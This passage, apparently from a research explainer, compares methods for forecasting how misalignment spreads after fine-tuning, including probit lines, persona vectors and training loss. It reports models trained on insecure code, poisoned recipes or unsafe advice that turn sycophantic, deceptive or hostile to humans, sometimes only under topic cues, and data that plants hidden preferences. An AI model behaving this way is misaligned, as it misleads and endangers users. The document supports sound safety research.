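The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to one about a fishing trip. Soligo and colleagues reported that good advice failed to confine the effects of bad medical advice, but this can't be because models are unable to use a topic as a boundary. Fish may be an easier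 topic to recognize than medicine.

Two changes to the training data reduced the remaining misalignment. The first was to use answers the model itself had written under the inoculation prompt. For GPT-4.1 trained on obviously wrong trivia answers, this lowered misalignment under the original prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. The second was to include reasoning that explained why a wrong answer was appropriate. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time after ordinary training, 6.3% after training on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% with the reasoning included. A fuller explanation in the data seems to weaken the inferred trait further, as explaining away predicts, although most of the drop occurred without the reasoning.

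The table compares the forecasts for training that scores only the answers with what happened.

| Change to the training data | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| More examples on one topic | Higher rates in and out of domain, same breadth; repeats add little | Betley and colleagues found more misalignment with larger datasets but not with extra passes; the effect on breadth is unknown |
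| More varied topics, same total | Slightly broader | Nadaf found a small increase on one measure and a decrease on another; judged answers were inconclusive |
| Same answers, innocent intent | Little or no broad trait | True of GPT-4o on standard questions; in Nadaf's Qwen model, the innocent version was at least as misaligned |
| Stated reason for the behaviour | Weaker trait, which returns when the reason does | Both confirmed in *Conditional misalignment*, but unrelated and even opposite prompts could also bring the trait back |

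## Forecasting from measurements of the model

Every forecast described so far started from a list of hypotheses. A forecaster can instead measure something about the model or its training data and rely on a pattern that held in earlier experiments. Such a forecast can succeed whether or not language models learn the way people do.

### Unaided guesses

Measurements of a model are worth making only if they predict generalization better than guessing does. Before releasing the insecure-code results, Betley and colleagues showed researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

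Ratings of surprise aren't probabilities, so they can't be scored as forecasts, but the researchers presumably expected little or no spread. Someone who forecast zero breadth would have missed the phenomenon entirely, yet their numerical error would have been only about 0.25 on the selected questions and less than 0.1 on the pre-registered ones.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models a more exact version of the task. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, using multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each. The forecaster receives a sample of the training data and descriptions of the model and the behaviour, and gives the probability that the behaviour will increase more than it does after harmless training.

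In this test, leading models did little better than chance at judging from a dataset whether a behaviour would increase. The main measure is the probability that a forecaster ranks a case where the behaviour increased above one where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.65, and others scored as low as 0.48. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45, though they were also weaker models. Newer models might do better.

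### One line for each pair of domains

Mukherjee and colleagues found a much more regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to agree too readily with users (sycophancy). For unsafe advice, they trained on medical or extreme-sports questions and also tested on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY repairs and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sports. They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, and also varied the amount of data, the number of epochs and other settings.

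Each run gave one in-domain rate and several out-of-domain rates. Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, which tends to bend any plot of one against another. The probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, removes these limits. It replaces a rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, the relationship was roughly a straight line:

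$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the intercept and $\beta$ is the slope. For each pair of domains, runs from all five models fell close to the same line. The line explained at least 90% of the variance (R² ≥ 0.9) in all 14 pairs in the main analysis. Longer training or a higher learning rate mostly moved a model along the line.

These fits look strong partly because the rates at which models learned the trait ranged from almost zero to almost 100%, and nearly any rising relationship looks strong over such a range. A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. In that test, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so the gap in R² probably reflects how much the rates varied as well as how good the predictions were.

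In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted less accurately than always guessing the held-out model's own average. The clearest exception was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A line fitted to those other models would greatly overstate how much OLMo-3-7B's rate of unsafe medical advice changes with further training on sports.

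### A worked forecast

For illustration, a line might have an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6. An in-domain rate of 80% has a probit value of 0.84. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.5 gives about 0, which converts back to 50%. An in-domain rate of 95% has a probit value of 1.64, and the same calculation gives 0.49, or 69%.

To calculate breadth as well, we can assume the untrained model shows the trait 1% of the time in-domain. The same line gives an out-of-domain baseline of 2.9% for that model.

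| In-domain rate | Forecast out-of-domain rate | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 69% | 0.70 |
| 99% | 81% | 0.80 |

Breadth changes along the line, so two models on the same line can differ in breadth just because one learned the trait more thoroughly. The trait also spreads most in the last stage of training, when a rise from 95% to 99% in-domain comes with a rise of about 13 points elsewhere.

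If a model mixes a narrow rule and a broad disposition whose weights stay in the same proportion, as weak sampling predicts for demonstrations on one topic, its breadth is constant. With a breadth of 0.60, the out-of-domain rate would level off near 60% however well the model learned the trait, whereas on a probit line with a positive slope it keeps rising towards 100%. The straight lines are therefore evidence against constant breadth in fine-tuning, though only mild evidence, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not fit a constant-breadth model to their data.

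An error of 10 points also affects the estimate of breadth more than it might seem. When the in-domain rate is 80%, an out-of-domain rate between 40% and 60% means a breadth between 0.47 and 0.72.

Early stopping may be a problem for the line. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the training task before they become misaligned, and that stopping at that point usually avoids misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. On the illustrative line, losing a tenth of a 95% in-domain rate would lower the out-of-domain rate only from 69% to 55%. The two findings may still be compatible, because performance on the training task isn't the same as the rate of a trait. Nadaf notes that early stopping removed the effect in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

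The lines may also not hold for larger models. The largest model used for them has 14 billion parameters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and consistent misalignment was concentrated among models with more than 200 billion parameters.

### Training only some of the layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, between 28 and 64 in these five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers at a time, training the last three gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains. From medical advice to DIY, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. By comparison, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved the slope by at most 0.13 within any domain.

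A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the intercept may differ too. The team therefore matched runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points, but many of those runs had hardly learned the trait. When both runs had an in-domain rate of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

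The team used the same training data whichever layers it trained, so a forecast based only on hypotheses and demonstrations would have missed this difference. A Bayesian could describe the difference afterwards as a change in the prior, but none of the earlier methods for estimating priors would have suggested it.

Nobody knows why depth matters. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers, and its slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. Training Qwen to answer questions about Wikipedia passages also gave lower slopes in later layers, so the cause may have little to do with personas.

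Sycophancy was an exception. Its out-of-domain rate was about equal to its in-domain rate, giving a breadth close to 1, whether the team trained the first layers or the last.

### Why each pair needs its own line

The equation has no term for the trait or the topics. A forecaster estimates its two numbers from earlier runs on one pair of domains and has to estimate them again for every new pair. A line fitted for medicine to DIY gives no forecast for medicine to philosophy, and no line exists for old bird names. Such lines also show that sycophancy spreads further than unsafe advice, but they don't explain why.

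The format of the questions may explain why sycophancy generalizes more easily. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it simply does, which restates the finding. In both of the printed sycophancy examples, the user gives a first name, states a mistaken belief about law or medicine, and gets enthusiastic agreement. If the test questions in other domains follow the same template, they closely resemble the training data in everything but subject. The unsafe-advice questions are more varied. To separate the trait from the template, an experimenter could test sycophancy on users who reveal a mistaken belief halfway through an ordinary request.

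The measured rates also depend on the judge. In a check on medical advice, the highest in-domain rate was 25% with the standard alignment and coherence ratings, compared with up to 98% under the team's own instructions. The points still formed a line, but a forecaster who fitted the line with one judge and measured the new model with another could be badly wrong. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, so each behaviour needs its own line.

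### Training loss

Using the line also requires measuring the new model's in-domain rate by sampling and judging its answers. Training loss needs no extra measurement, because the training software already records it. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rises as the loss falls, and they describe the relationship as roughly logarithmic. In their experiment with learning-rate schedules, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark and 0.51 on 200 everyday questions.

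Because loss reflects only the training answers, it predicts the strength of a trait but not its breadth. The relationship between loss and strength may be the same pattern as the probit line in different units. A forecaster can estimate a model's final misalignment from the first part of its training run, but can't compare losses across datasets, because some answers are harder to predict word for word than others. In one case, Phi-4's loss fell quickly and then levelled off, which left little to forecast from.

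### Which questions will go wrong

Other predictors rank the test questions instead of estimating an overall rate. Li and colleagues' distance measure, which had an average rank correlation of −0.73, needs only the untrained model, the training prompts and the test prompts. It gives an order but no rates. They plot averages over as many as 20 prompts, so the score for any single prompt would be harder to predict.

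A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why distance works as a predictor. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much the model's internal activity on each test prompt overlapped with its activity on the training prompts. Fine-tuning then shifted activity on the prompts with more overlap in directions more like the shifts on the training prompts. In a middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variance in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. The result supports the mechanism but not the forecast itself, because a shift in activity isn't the same as a misaligned answer.

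Zhang and colleagues also predicted scores for individual questions. They projected the model's activity on each prompt before fine-tuning onto 150 random directions, then used a regression on those values to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variance. It did better for models trained on financial advice than for one trained on insecure code. For everyday questions after financial training, the typical error was about 20 points, compared with 26.5 for guessing the average.

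The inputs to this regression are available before training, but fitting it requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the forecaster must train the model first. The method can then save the forecaster from judging thousands of further answers. It is still unknown whether a regression fitted to one model would work for another.

The distance measure barely predicts how small changes in wording affect a question's "evil" score. Li and colleagues added random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of the eight standard questions. The meaning hardly changed, but a question's score varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The correlations between distance and score ranged from −0.12 to −0.06 for these versions and from −0.23 to +0.07 for paraphrases.

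They did better with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on their 822 chatbot prompts. This direction's correlations with the changes ranged from 0.33 to 0.75, but like the regression, it requires a finished training run. These results also suggest that a forecast for a single question should cover several wordings of that question.

### Movement towards a persona

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors. To find the vector for "evil", they compared a model's internal activity when a system prompt told it to be evil with its activity when the prompt told it to be kind. The difference between the two is a direction, and projecting the model's activity onto it measures how far the model has moved towards the persona.

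*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured this kind of movement in Qwen2.5 models, using internal activity instead of judged answers. LoRA training on insecure code moved the models by 0.11 to 0.15 along a misalignment direction, while the same training on secure code hardly moved them. But full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved the models away from the persona, so a rule calibrated on LoRA runs could fail there. The probit slopes for medical advice, by contrast, were similar under both methods.

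The direction also depends on the data. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content, and the misalignment directions of the two resulting Qwen models had a similarity of only 0.46. Projections onto a misalignment direction inconsistently predicted the effects of small wording changes, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69.

A more ambitious method is meant to simulate training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal activity over the training examples and added a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions. The method changes no weights and took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. They tested it on data that looks innocuous but can give a model a hidden preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

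| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the increase, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. The researchers also chose the best result from a range of multiples, which a forecaster couldn't do without knowing the answer.

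### Learning from many training runs

Chatbots may do badly at this task because they have no record of how earlier training runs turned out. Chen and colleagues built a system that supplies one. It combines four numbers:

- how often the behaviour increased in earlier runs on other datasets and weaker models;
- how consistently the new data push towards that behaviour, as rated by a language model that has inspected the dataset;
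- the highest such rating for any of the behaviours, which serves as a measure of how broad the effect will be;
- how often the untrained model already picks the misaligned answer.

A logistic regression learns how to weigh them. On stronger models and datasets it had not seen, the system scored 0.80 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.65 for the best chatbot.

The system's probabilities were more modestly useful. The behaviour increased in roughly 22% of the test cases, and forecasting 22% every time would give a mean squared error (Brier score) of about 0.17, compared with the system's 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers but no regression, ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were inaccurate, with an error of 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

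The third number, the dataset's strongest push in any direction, had a correlation of 0.79 with how many behaviours increased after training. Of the two ratings, the regression relied almost entirely on this one. A dataset that pushes hard towards one kind of misbehaviour thus tends to produce others. The fourth number was nearly useless and, used alone, ranked cases worse than chance (0.41). This weakens the case for estimating a prior from how often an untrained model shows the trait.

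The system forecasts whether a behaviour will increase but not by how much. It learned from multiple-choice answers. When Chen and colleagues used its signals to filter training data, the resulting models usually chose fewer misaligned options, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### The predictors compared

| Predictor | What it needs | What it predicts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
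| Unaided guess | Nothing | Whether a trait will spread | Near chance for chatbots; experts were surprised by the first case |
| Distance from the training data | Activations before training | Which questions go wrong | Gives no rates; misses effects of wording |
| Adding average activity | Activations before training | Strength of one behaviour | Often the wrong size, sometimes the wrong direction |
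| Training loss | One training run | Strength | Can't separate strength from breadth |
| Movement along a persona vector | One training run | Strength | Changes with the data and the training method |
| Regression on prompt activations | One training run with judged answers | Which questions go wrong | Leaves about half the variance or more unexplained |
| Probit line | Many runs on the same pair of domains, and the new in-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, and so breadth | Needs a new line for each pair; some models don't fit |
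| Four-number system | Many runs on other datasets | Whether each behaviour increases | Gives no size; relies on multiple-choice answers |

Two predictors from earlier sections also work without a list of rules. The belief-dynamics equation predicts strength in prompts, and Nadaf's first-update measurement predicts which groups of questions will shift.

Only the probit line predicts breadth as a number, and it requires the most data from the case it predicts. The four-number system can make forecasts for an unfamiliar dataset, but they are much less specific. No predictor in the table reliably estimates the breadth of a new trait before any training.

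### Choosing a predictor

The choice depends mainly on how much training the forecaster can afford and which earlier runs exist.

1. If the demonstrations will go in a prompt, run the prompt. A few hundred answers cost little, and researchers have tested most of these predictors only on fine-tuned models. Distance from the insecure-code data, for example, did not predict which questions went wrong when Li and colleagues used prompts instead.
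2. For fine-tuning, look for earlier runs with the same trait and the same two domains. If they exist, fit a probit line, using the same judge and training the same layers. Before the new model is ready, enter a range of plausible in-domain rates. On the illustrative line, 80 to 95% gives 50 to 69%, and allowing 10 points for error widens this to roughly 40 to 79%.
3. If there is no such line, train one small model and measure breadth directly on near, middle and far topics. Use the loss to judge what longer training would do, and distance to choose further questions to test. Don't assume that a larger model will behave the same way.
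4. If no training is possible, use a system like that of Chen and colleagues to estimate whether the trait will increase, and distance to estimate where. Neither supports a precise figure for breadth.
5. If the trait is unlike anything in the earlier runs, as old bird names would have been, go back to the list of hypotheses. Use it to decide which topics to test, and treat its percentages as rough guesses.

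In the last three cases, the forecaster should also write down the average result for the most similar traits already measured. A method that isn't more accurate than that average over a series of forecasts isn't worth using.
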